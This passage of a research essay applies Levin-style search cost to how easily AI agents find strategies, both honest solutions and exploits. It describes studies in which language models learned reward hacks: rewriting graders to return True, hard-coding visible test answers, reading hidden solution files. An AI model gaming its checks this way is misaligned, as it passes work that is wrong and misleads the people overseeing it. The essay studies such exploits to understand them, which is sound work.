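Here σ² is the variance of the policy's results, R is their average, and r* is the best average that any policy can achieve. The constant z depends on how confident we want to be, and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The expression in brackets is the margin by which the policy exceeds the threshold, and halving it quadruples the number of trials. The full measure of difficulty adds log₂ B to the other two terms.

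He invents some cases and adds one artificial result of 0 and one of 1 to each, so that a short run of luck isn't enough to confirm a policy. Confirming that a policy clears a threshold of 0.45 takes about 14 trials if it always scores 0.5, but about 98 if it scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time, even though the average is the same. In another pair of cases, a 10-bit policy takes 200 steps and has to clear a threshold of 0.5. The total is 19.6 bits if the policy always scores 1 and 24.2 bits if it always scores 0.51, so the lower-scoring policy takes about 23 times as much effort to find and confirm.

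An unreliable exploit should thus be harder to find than one would expect from its length and running time, but only if the searcher has to confirm that it works. Levin search as described above stops at the first success, and reinforcement learning makes a rewarded attempt more probable without checking whether it succeeded by chance.

Two simple tasks test whether the definition makes sense. In both, the agent must output a fixed string, which it gets to see after each trial. One string is short and the other is a long text, but both tasks ought to be easy. The best policy for the short string just contains it, while for the long text a policy that copies what appeared after the previous trial is much shorter. With invented numbers, a policy containing an incompressible text of 10,000 bits must itself be about that long, while an instruction to copy might take 30 bits. A search restricted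 to policies that ignore earlier trials would therefore give the long-text task a difficulty of at least 10,000. To avoid this, Hernández-Orallo includes policies in the search that carry memory from one trial to the next, some of which are themselves methods of learning.

That creates the opposite problem if the number of trials is unlimited. "Try every possible program and keep the best" is a short policy that wastes an enormous number of trials at the start, but over infinitely many trials the waste averages out to nothing. Some quite different tasks would then get the same solution and difficulty. He avoids this by considering a finite number of trials, and in the final version the need for confirmation determines that number.

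His measure rates a task by the acceptable policy that is easiest to find, with length measured on a reference machine. Search cost is defined for one strategy and one agent. To get a task's difficulty for a particular agent, we can measure lengths with that agent's prior and take the minimum search cost over all acceptable strategies. If the checker in the coding example accepted only honest solutions, the task would have a difficulty of 17.6 bits for this agent. Because the checker also accepts hard-coded answers, the difficulty is 9.3 bits. If an agent improves rapidly on such a task, the task may be easier than its designer thinks.

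*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) reports that a variant of Kt accurately captured how hard people found series problems from IQ tests. It warns against relying on human difficulty when assessing machines, because many tasks that are very hard for people are very easy for machines, and vice versa. It also suggests calling an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it. The later definition considers only the best policy, though Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that combining several would be more robust. Solomonoff's 2⁵⁰ programs illustrate the same point about description length.

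### How much should time count?

Schmidhuber's *speed prior* also combines program length with running time, but it is used to predict how a sequence will continue. Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives the most weight to data with short programs, however long those programs take to run. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objects that this can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) describe a speed prior as a distribution that gives low probability to strings that nobody could compute efficiently.

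A speed prior is a belief about what kind of process produced the data. Search cost keeps the agent's prior and the running time separate, because a slow strategy needn't be unlikely. An agent may think of it at once and then need an hour to carry it out. If we used a speed prior for P and then divided T by P, we would count time twice.

It is fair to ask why one doubling of time should cost exactly one bit. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has an argument that this is the least weight we can reasonably give to time. Suppose we want a program with some property that we can check, and we score programs by

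L + λ log₂ T,

where lower is better and λ is the weight on time. The best direct solution has length L and running time T. There is also a rival program of only c bits, which contains a description of the property and an instruction to run Levin search until something satisfies it. The rival takes about 2^L·T steps, so its score is c + λ(L + log₂ T). It beats the direct solution if

c + λL < L.

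This can never happen with λ = 1, but with λ = 1/2 it happens whenever L is more than 2c. In Christiano's example, the direct solution has 1,000 bits and takes 2^2000 steps, so it scores 2,000 with λ = 1/2. The rival takes 2^3000 steps but scores only about 1,500 because its description is very short.

If we give time too little weight, our search for a solution returns a program that does its own searching. That program's rules determine which solution we get, so we can no longer predict it from our scores. Christiano suspects that this could cause particular trouble when the check is only approximate. Hernández-Orallo's policy of trying every program wins for the same reason, since its search time carries no weight over infinitely many trials.

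A weight of λ = 1 keeps the direct solution ahead only of methods that search by brute force. Suppose a cleverer method can fill in a 1,000-bit program with 2^500 steps of local search, which improves a candidate by small changes. That method scores about 500 bits and beats the direct solution. To prevent this, each doubling of time would have to add two bits to the score. T/P is therefore a natural choice for comparing strategies by blind search, but a better search method can change how much weight time should get.

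### Are the constants too large?

The practical objection is that 2^L is enormous for any interesting program. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, notes that finding a 400-bit solution would take about 2^400 times as long as running it, which is impossible in the observable universe. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited use in practice to this constant factor. Marcus Hutter found a search that reduces the factor to almost 1, but, as Schmidhuber explains in *The New AI* (2003), it first has to search through proofs, which adds a constant that may itself be huge.

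Such figures rule out Levin search as a way to write long programs from scratch, but T/P can still measure obviousness, because blind search will never find a strategy that has 400 bits under the agent's prior. The measure is useful for strategies that the agent's knowledge has already made short. In his 1979 notes, Solomonoff expected the solutions of interest to have probabilities above 2⁻¹⁰, so that a search would take about 1,000 times as long as the solution. He planned to use training sequences to keep each jump this small.

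Knowledge greatly reduces search time because that time grows exponentially with the length of the solution's description. Solomonoff considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has probability 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes more than 300 years. If earlier experience halves the length of its description, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds.

Many comparisons don't depend on the constants. Running every strategy on a computer 1,000 times slower multiplies each T by 1,000 and leaves their order unchanged. In the coding example, the edit and the honest solution would change places only if the ratio of their probabilities were wrong by a factor of ten. For hard-coding and editing, the factor is 32. These margins are comfortable if we have measured the probabilities but rather thin if we have guessed them, since a factor of ten is only 3.3 bits.

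Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous, even for universal search. He accepts that every wasted bit in a program's description doubles the search time, so an efficient searcher needs a language that wastes hardly any. But he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, and people still proved Fermat's theorem. He takes this as a sign that humans have a built-in method of guessing that is efficient and fairly universal, and adds that people largely agree on what is "neat" and what is cumbersome. He admits that this is only a feeling. Agreement in taste suggests that people have similar priors, but it doesn't show that those priors are efficient.

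### Searchers that learn as they go

Levin search is blind, which means that a failed program gives it no information except that this program failed. People and most computer methods get much more information from a failed attempt. Solomonoff claimed near-optimality only for blind search, and in his 1979 notes he suggested using the degree of success of earlier attempts to choose later ones. Grace Solomonoff's notes include a similar proposal from Alex Solomonoff to give more processor time to a program that has printed part of the right answer and less to one that has printed nothing for a long time.

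One reply is that any method of learning from failure is itself a program, so Levin search will eventually try it. If the method has probability Pₘ and solves the problem in time Tₘ, including its failed attempts, the search ends within about 2Tₘ/Pₘ, which may be far less than the bound for the solution itself. Copying the long text in Hernández-Orallo's example is a method of this kind. But the reply makes T/P harder to use for forecasts, because someone who knows the probability of a strategy may not know every method by which the agent could arrive at it.

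Solomonoff's other reply is to update the prior during the search. He says Levin search is then within a factor of four of the best possible method, compared with a factor of two when the prior stays fixed. Both figures assume that the prior contains everything relevant that the searcher knows. He acknowledges that this is a demanding condition, because turning knowledge into probabilities isn't always straightforward.

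A strategy may also become harder to find if the prior changes. If early success with hard-coding lowered the agent's probability of editing the grader from 2⁻¹² to 2⁻¹⁵, the calculated search time for the edit would rise from 20,480 to 163,840. The figure of 20,480 was an upper bound only for a search that kept its prior. A forecast for a learning agent therefore has to use the agent's current probabilities. The time per attempt can also change if the agent abandons slow attempts and restarts, or branches out from a promising partial solution.

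## Search cost for agents that sample

Levin search runs candidate programs side by side, but a language model generates one token at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far. Two attempts at the same prompt can therefore differ in content and length, so we need to define how long a random process takes to solve a problem before we can apply search cost to a language model.

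Achille and Soatto treat the agent as a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. For a language model, the state is its internal record of the tokens so far. A chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before answering, is then a path through these states, or a *trajectory*. A trajectory h has a length T(h), roughly its number of tokens, and a probability ν(h), the product of the probabilities of its steps. The *proper time* to get from prompt x to answer a is

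τ(x ⇒ a) = min T(h)/ν(h),

where the minimum is over all trajectories that start at x and end with a. This is T/P again, with a trajectory in place of a program.

### Why guessing saves nothing

The ratio may look arbitrary, but Achille and Soatto have an example that motivates it. Take a function that is easy to compute but that we can reverse only by trying inputs. Given an output, the task is to find the input, a string of n binary digits. A deterministic machine has up to 2ⁿ candidates to try. A randomised machine can guess the first k digits and then try the 2^(n−k) ways of filling in the rest. Its trajectories are shorter by a factor of 2ᵏ, but the guess is right with probability only 2^(−k), so

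T/ν = 2^(n−k) / 2^(−k) = 2ⁿ.

With n = 20 and k = 10, a successful attempt takes 1,024 steps instead of about a million, but only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. Counting only the steps in successful attempts would make the second machine look a thousand times faster, although both do the same brute-force search. For the same reason, the transcript of a successful exploit shows how long the exploit took but not how hard it was to find.

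The search cost of a strategy with several stages is the sum of the stages' lengths divided by the product of their probabilities. Suppose that editing the grader in the coding example requires locating it, which takes 2 units and has probability 1/16, and then changing it, which takes 3 units and has probability 1/256. The stages have proper times of 32 and 768, but the whole edit has a search cost of 5 × 4,096 = 20,480. A strategy can therefore have a very high search cost even if each step is fairly plausible.

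### Levin tree search

Proper time is useful because a real search can achieve it. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's idea to trees of actions. Each node in the tree stands for a sequence of actions, and the policy gives it a probability π(n), the product of the probabilities along its branch. To expand a node, the algorithm checks whether it is a goal and, if not, adds its children to the list of candidates. *Levin tree search* always expands the candidate with the lowest

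d(n)/π(n),

where d(n) is the node's depth, counting the root as 1.

A search that always expands the most probable node first may never reach the goal. Suppose the root has two children, each with probability 1/2. Every node on the left branch has only one possible move, so the branch is an endless chain of nodes with probability 1/2. The right branch keeps splitting in two, and the goal is a node there with probability 1/4. The search follows the chain forever because every node on it is more probable than the goal. In Levin tree search, a node on the chain has a cost of twice its depth, while the goal, at depth 3, has a cost of 12. Levin tree search therefore reaches the goal before it gets past depth 6 on the chain.

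The search makes at most c expansions, where c is the lowest value of d/π among the goals. The ratio d/π only rises along a branch, because depth increases and probability never does, so every node the search expands before reaching the goal has a ratio of at most c. Each node n at the end of an explored branch accounts for at most d(n) expansions, namely itself and its ancestors, and d(n) ≤ c·π(n). Each node divides its probability among its children, so the probabilities of the end nodes sum to at most 1. Summing over the end nodes therefore gives at most c expansions.

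An algorithm that knows only the policy can do little better than this. According to *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023), every policy has sets of problems on which any algorithm needs about d/π expansions in the worst case.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, using a neural network as the policy. One sampled attempt per level solved 669 levels on average, and 200 attempts per level solved 881. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000. When they replaced the network with a policy that made all moves equally likely, and allowed 100,000 expansions per level, the search solved 88.

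*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to small language models, treating each short reasoning step as an action. A model can continue a text in far too many ways to list, so the search samples at most three continuations per node. The guarantee therefore covers only the endings in the sampled tree. On a set of logic puzzles, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a search that commits to one branch and backtracks only when it has to. On block-stacking problems that needed twelve moves, no model exceeded 6.5%. A good search procedure can't make up for a policy that gives the right moves very little probability.

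### Many paths to success

Proper time depends only on the best single trajectory, but most strategies can be carried out through many. For the 256 grader edits of 20 bits each, at 5 units per attempt, the proper time is 5 × 2²⁰, or about 5.2 million units. But an agent that samples will make any one of the 256 edits about once in 4,096 attempts, which takes 20,480 units.

To account for this, let F(t) be the probability that one attempt succeeds within t steps. If we stop every attempt at t and start again, we need 1/F(t) attempts on average, so the expected time is at most t/F(t). Achille and Soatto define the cost as the lowest value this can take:

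τ* = inf t/F(t).

With only one successful trajectory, this equals proper time. In the coding example, the result depends heavily on the cutoff:

| Cutoff t | Strategies that fit | F(t) | t/F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Editing the grader | 1/4,096 | 20,480 |
| 10 | Editing and hard-coding | 65/4,096 | 630 |
| 200 | All three | 69/4,096 | 11,872 |

The best cutoff is 10 units, just long enough to hard-code the answers. An agent that restarts on this schedule will never solve the problem honestly. Someone who shortened the time limit to get more passes per hour would see the pass rate go up and might not notice that hard-coding was the reason.

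Sampling can be far more efficient than tree search when there are many goals, each unlikely to be reached. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree that splits in two at every step, where half of the nodes at depth d are goals. Levin tree search must expand at least 2ᵈ nodes before it reaches a goal, which is over a million for d = 20. An agent that samples paths to that depth succeeds half the time on average. If there is only one goal, however, tree search beats sampling with an unknown cutoff by a factor of roughly d².

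We rarely know F(t) in advance, so we can't calculate the best cutoff. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts the classic result by Michael Luby and colleagues, who showed that a fixed cutoff is optimal for a known distribution and devised a sequence of cutoffs for an unknown one. Orseau and colleagues use a simpler sequence,

1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, …

Half of the attempts get one step, a quarter get two, an eighth get four and so on, so every length gets a similar share of the total time. They prove that the expected time is at most

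t + (t/F(t)) · (log₂(t/F(t)) + 6.1)

for whichever t makes this smallest. In the coding example, that is about 9,700 units, or 15 times the cost with the ideal cutoff. Restarting can also be a mistake. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that if an algorithm always takes the same time, Luby's schedule can be slower than simply letting it finish.

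### When waiting takes forever

The simplest way to use a language model is to sample an answer, wait for it to finish, check it, and repeat until one is correct. The expected time for this can be infinite even if the model is nearly always quick. Suppose it gives a correct answer after 1,000 tokens with probability 99% and otherwise reasons forever. The expected time is then infinite, and it would still be infinite if the 1% were any smaller probability above zero.

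The average length of an attempt can be infinite even if every attempt eventually ends. Achille and Soatto give the example of a system that, for every n, has probability ε·2^(−n) of entering a trajectory of length 2ⁿ. Each n adds ε to the average, so the sum over all n is infinite.

A scheduled search avoids the problem. In the first example, restarting after 1,000 tokens gives an expected time of 1,000/0.99, or about 1,010 tokens. Levin tree search also works well. It expands nodes in increasing order of depth divided by probability. For a node at depth d on the endless branch, this is d/0.01 = 100d, so the search expands only about ten of those nodes before it reaches the answer.

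Language models usually have a token limit, so the average number of tokens they use can't be infinite, but they can still waste a lot of time. With a limit of a million tokens, the model in the example would need about 11,100 tokens on average, 11 times as many as with the shorter cutoff.

Achille and Soatto also consider an agent that runs each attempt to the end and chooses what to attempt with probability proportional to ν(h)/T(h). Its expected total time is again T/ν. But the agent has to predict how long an approach will take before trying it. Calculating this exactly is infeasible, so they propose training a model to approximate it.

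Whether to restart also depends on how much an unfinished attempt has already achieved. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, divide success into discovering a strategy and executing it. Let α be the chance of discovering a workable strategy in each block of computing time, and let e(j) be the chance of completing it within j blocks, counting the block in which the discovery happened. The chance of success within K blocks is then

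s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) · e(K − k + 1),

where the sum runs over the block k of the discovery. If execution always fits into the block of the discovery, it doesn't matter how we divide a budget among attempts. But suppose α is 0.1 and execution always takes two blocks. With a budget of eight blocks, eight short attempts never succeed, four attempts of two blocks succeed 34% of the time, and one long attempt succeeds 52% of the time.

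Hasan and colleagues measured both parts on 57 olympiad problems, using blocks of 200,000 tokens. To isolate execution, they gave the models a solution sketch of at most 25 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 such attempts within one block. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so its unfinished attempts were more often worth continuing. The best schedule, like search cost, depends on the agent. Opus solved fewer problems when it always restarted than when it always continued, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did far worse by always continuing than by always restarting.

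### What the agent can express

Achille and Soatto use proper time to extend Levin's theorem to language models. A *universal solver* is a system that solves every checkable task at most a constant factor slower than any other solver A. To build one, we let a model propose programs and run what it proposes. If it proposes A with probability m(A), the cost is at most

C · τ_A / m(A),

where τ_A is A's own proper time and C is the overhead of simulating it. They stress that a language model is not an optimal solver by itself, because of the endless attempts described above. The solver is an agent that combines the model with a search procedure.

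This construction requires a system that can carry out any computation. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that language models can do this with an unlimited string of text as memory. The researchers found a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model correctly execute all 1,857 rules of a simple universal computer. Networks with random weights could do the same after the researchers trained a translation between the computer's symbols and the network's. The researchers conclude that training makes computations easier to elicit but doesn't add to what a model can compute. In terms of search cost, an untrained network can express every strategy, but the useful ones have such low probabilities that sampling would almost never produce them.

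Real agents are more limited, and a strategy they cannot express has infinite search cost. If we take away write access to the grader's file in the coding example, the search cost of editing it rises from 20,480 to infinity, while that of hard-coding stays at 640. The limits can also come from the sampling method. A language model gives every token some probability, but Pendurkar and Sharon sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each point, as is common. A strategy that needs any other token then has probability zero.

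Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing the policy with one that treats all actions equally. If both get half the weight, the guarantee is at most twice that of the better policy alone. They also tried adding 1% random noise to each move in Sokoban. Easier levels took longer, but total expansions fell from 6.6 million to 5.0 million because the hardest levels needed moves that the network had almost ruled out.

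Variety seems to matter for language models too. *LiTS* (Li and Tao, 2026) found that when the possible actions are unlimited, a lack of diversity in the model's proposals hurts tree search more than poor reward estimates do.

### If the checker is wrong

The proof for Levin tree search assumes only that the search stops at a goal node, so it doesn't need Achille and Soatto's assumption that the checker is always right. The goal nodes can be all the outputs that a flawed checker accepts. The theorems then bound the time needed to find whichever accepted output is easiest to reach, intended or not. In the coding example, they guarantee only that the agent passes within about 640 units, possibly with a dishonest solution.

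Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how often an agent ends up with a correct answer. Let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and a the chance that an attempt is both accepted and correct. If the agent makes N attempts and submits a random one of those accepted, its chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More attempts make the agent more likely to have something to submit, but the result never exceeds a/s. In the coding example, this maximum is 4/69, or 5.8%. With the "best" cutoff of 10 units, the maximum is zero.

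A flawed checker can seem reliable in a small trial. If it accepts a wrong attempt with probability f, wrong acceptances lower the chance of success over N attempts by at most N·f. With f = 0.001, the loss is at most one percentage point for ten attempts, but for a thousand attempts the bound is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

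Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the ceiling on real code. They took programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests and ran more thorough tests on them. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. These models are old now, but better models won't remove the ceiling as long as the checker accepts some of their mistakes.

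Stroebl and colleagues contrast such tests with proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. They consider it less serious when a checker rejects correct answers, since the agent can try again. That is true if there are no exploits. If the tests in the coding example rejected half of all honest solutions, the search cost of an honest pass would double to 409,600, while that of hard-coding would stay at 640.

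### Savants

Achille and Soatto see a danger in giving agents too much computing power, even with a perfect checker. An agent that isn't penalized for time can earn full reward by trying everything, so it doesn't need to learn anything about the tasks. They call such a system a *savant*. For instance, a chess program with unlimited time could find the best move by searching through every continuation.

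They argue that each bit of relevant information an agent has learned can halve its search time. If a task takes 2⁴⁰ steps without any learning and the agent is allowed 2²⁰, it has to learn 20 bits. With 2³⁰ steps it needs 10, and with 2⁴⁰ it needs none. They therefore expect that as models and their time budgets grow together, the amount learned will first rise and then fall. But the argument is about how much an agent *needs* to learn, and an agent with time to spare might still learn shortcuts. They support the argument with a sketched curve rather than an experiment.

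Their remedy is to subtract λ log τ from the reward, where λ sets the weight on time, so faster solutions earn more. This works as intended only if the checker is right. In the coding example, the grader gives hard-coding and the honest solution the same reward, but log₂ of the search cost is 8.3 lower for hard-coding, so its reward after the penalty is 8.3λ higher.

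## How experience, hints and partial rewards lower the cost

The claim that each bit of relevant information can halve an agent's search time follows from the formula for search cost. A successful trajectory h that takes ℓ(h) bits to specify under the agent's prior has a search cost of 2^ℓ(h) · T(h), where T(h) is its length. Now suppose that the agent learns from some data D, which changes the number of bits to ℓ(h|D). If we divide the old cost by the new one, T(h) cancels:

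speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

The exponent is the information that the data and the solution share, as far as this agent can use it. Achille and Soatto take the best case to be an agent whose code lengths match those of the shortest programs. The exponent is then the *algorithmic mutual information*,

I(h:D) = K(h) − K(h|D),

so the logarithm of the best speed-up equals I(h:D), apart from small terms. With ten shared bits, the search is 1,024 times faster, and an hour's search takes three and a half seconds.

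The data can be anything the agent learns from, including training examples, a prompt or documents it looks up. If a piece of code keeps appearing in successful programs, an agent can give it a short name, which makes every future program that uses it easier to find. A hint in a prompt has the same effect. A complete plan removes all the bits, leaving only the time needed to carry it out. In the coding example, the file that explained how to change the grader reduced the edit from 12 bits to 3, so its search cost fell from 20,480 units to 40.

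Experience can also slow a real agent down, as in the car wash question, where it adds bits to the right answer.

### A limit set by the source of the tasks

Past data can help with a new task only through what the two have in common, namely the process that generated both. If a program of K(q) bits fully describes this process, the data and the new solution can't share much more than K(q) bits, except by coincidence. Achille and Soatto therefore get the bound

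log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(q).

If a 20-bit program generates all the tasks, training can make the search at most about a million times faster. Achille and Soatto stress that this conflicts with the usual view that simplicity helps learning. A simple source leaves little to learn, even if the solutions it produces look complicated.

Human writing doesn't appear to have a low limit of this kind. There is evidence that the information shared by two successive passages of n tokens grows roughly as n^0.8. One proposed explanation models the world as an endless supply of fixed facts, a few of which come up constantly while most come up rarely. Longer passages have more of these facts in common, so reading more continues to be useful.

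The formulas apply equally to exploits and honest solutions, but experience may well help the agent find exploits more. Suppose the agent in the coding example works on many unrelated problems checked by the same grader. It learns a lot about the grader from the earlier tasks, but little about the next problem. If this experience saves 9 bits on the edit and 2 on the honest solution, the search for the edit becomes 512 times shorter and the search for the honest solution only four times shorter.

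### Stepping stones

Partial rewards reduce the number of attempts even more. Suppose a strategy requires two discoveries, each with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per attempt, and only the complete strategy earns a reward. The agent has to make both discoveries in the same attempt, which takes about 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. If the first discovery earns its own reward, the agent finds it after about 1,024 attempts, learns to repeat it, and makes the second after about another 1,024. The total is about 2 · 2¹⁰ = 2,048 attempts, 1/512 as many as without the partial reward. With n discoveries of b bits each (a probability of 2^(-b) per attempt), the number of attempts falls from about 2^(nb) to n · 2^b.

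This assumes that the agent always repeats the first discovery once it has been rewarded. If the reward only raises the probability of repeating it to r, the second stage takes 1,024/r attempts. With r = 1/8, the total is 9,216 attempts, still 114 times fewer than without the partial reward.

Partial rewards can accidentally lower the search cost of an exploit. In the coding example, the agent has to locate the grader before it can change it. Suppose the designer gives some credit for finding and reading the tests, which seems a sensible habit. The agent learns to locate the grader after about 32 units of search. Each attempt to change it then takes 5 units and succeeds with probability 1/256, which adds 1,280 units on average. The search cost of the edit falls from 20,480 to about 1,312 units, although the designer never rewarded any part of the change.

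### Learning Towers of Hanoi from an easier task

Solomonoff's training sequences are stepping stones that a trainer sets out to keep each conceptual jump small. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* describes a system that puts this into practice, the optimal ordered problem solver. It searches programs much as Levin search does, but it permanently stores each program that succeeds. Later programs can call a stored program, or copy it and change the copy. Half the search time goes to extending the newest program and half to writing a new one that solves all the tasks so far.

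He tested it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On an ordinary personal computer of the time, the system couldn't solve the puzzle with more than three disks within a week.

He then started it on an easier task, writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general solution in about 0.3 days. Within a few more days, it found a program that solves Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. It ran this program on every size up to 30 disks, which takes over a billion moves even with the shortest solution. The whole search took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

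The successful program starts with three instructions that raise the probability of every instruction used in the earlier solution. Several of those earlier instructions help write a procedure that calls itself, which both tasks need. The three opening instructions have a combined probability of 0.003, which adds about 8 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that solving the easier task first made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, a net saving of about 10 bits. The boost must therefore have saved about 18 bits on the rest of the program.

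Schmidhuber gave the system considerable help by choosing its programming language, making some useful instructions more probable from the start, and picking the easier task in the hope that it would teach the system about recursion. He expects stored programs to become harder to benefit from as they accumulate, because the search has to specify which part of which program to use.

### Exploits that arrive with the training data

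Many developers begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, and continue with reinforcement learning. If a few of the examples show cheating, an exploit can be much easier to find by the time reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file states the problem and another checks the answer, and the model can rewrite both. The researchers could calculate the correct result exactly, so they could count the attempts that passed only by cheating.

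They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as developers commonly do. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, the model had cheated, although nobody had asked it to.

With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini solutions, some of which cheated, before reinforcement learning. These models still hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several started within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated in over 96% of attempts. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its rate near zero, so those examples were responsible.

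The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned, because they made one in particular easier to find. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always made the checking function return "True". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without fine-tuning, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. Cheating generally began later with 5% than with the higher proportions. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three sets, even though the 5% set contained only 100 cheating examples. The same model had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the full set. The proportion of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, as we'd expect if fine-tuning teaches the model how probable each strategy should be.

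Some of the cheating transferred to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%, so the search cost of cheating fell from about 5 bits to 1.4. The model cheated by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, a method the training examples hadn't shown. A language model classified which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

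The same data affected models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, even after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. We can't work out an exploit's new search cost from the data alone, because it also depends on what each model learns from the data.

### Transfer to exploits the model has not seen

EleutherAI measured transfer more directly with djinn, its collection of coding problems with flawed checkers. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. The problem descriptions contained clues to each exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

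Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploit types when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of them, while Qwen fell below 5%. The instruction therefore lowered the search cost by about half a bit for GPT-OSS and at least 2.8 bits for Qwen. The two models were about equally able to find the exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become likely to look for them unprompted.

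Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. The two models managed a few exploits, such as replacing the function under test with a fake, only after fine-tuning. EleutherAI also tried reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen 3 models and saw very little cheating unless the prompt asked for it. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that Qwen 3 models were slower to start cheating, though Qwen3-8B still did so after seeing examples.

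An agent can also learn an exploit from its own earlier attempts, without any change to its parameters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered all of them. Once a model had looked up the hidden solution, it almost always did so again. The first success put the solution's approximate location and the method into the agent's context, so repeating the exploit took hardly any bits of search. In some runs, the model may simply have been more inclined to cheat from the start, which would also make repeated cheating more common.

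A simpler experiment in the same study varied how well the solution was hidden. When the prompt stated the solution file's location, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 looked it up in every run. When the file was in the home directory, where a single command would have listed it, neither model looked it up in any of 30 runs. The location takes very few bits to describe, so a small hint had a large effect, though the models may also have taken the statement as permission to read the file.

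### Can training find what the model almost never does?

Examples or hints made the exploit easier to find in most of these cases. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning by itself can reach strategies that the starting policy almost never produces.

The sceptical case rests on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In another experiment, training raised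 pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

The trained models' answers were also fairly probable under the original policies, but this check used only two problems. The researchers read the reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in one set to rule out lucky guesses, and found that the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

Training lowered the search cost of many likely solutions and raised it for some rare ones. If this holds generally, we can tell from a fixed prior which strategies can appear, but not how frequent they will become.

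This limit is less reassuring for exploits than for honest solutions. Yue and colleagues compared training algorithms on 2,000 problems, using 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Over 500 steps, that would be 512,000 attempts, or 256 per problem. A 16-bit solution that works on only one problem would probably never appear, while a 16-bit exploit that works on every problem would appear about eight times. Drawing 256 samples from the starting policy would have only a 0.4% chance of revealing that exploit.

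### Partial credit and a little help

Yue and colleagues studied training that mainly rewards correct final answers. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) also gave partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of problems, the program had to accept robots whose coloured tape contained a given pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. With 100 test problems, that would put the probability that an attempt succeeds below about 1 in 4,000, which is a search cost of at least 12 bits.

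The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for passing every test. The researchers then rewarded it for the fraction of tests it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, but the model was now close enough to a full solution to find one on very rare occasions. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps before it suddenly learned the strategy and reached nearly 100%.

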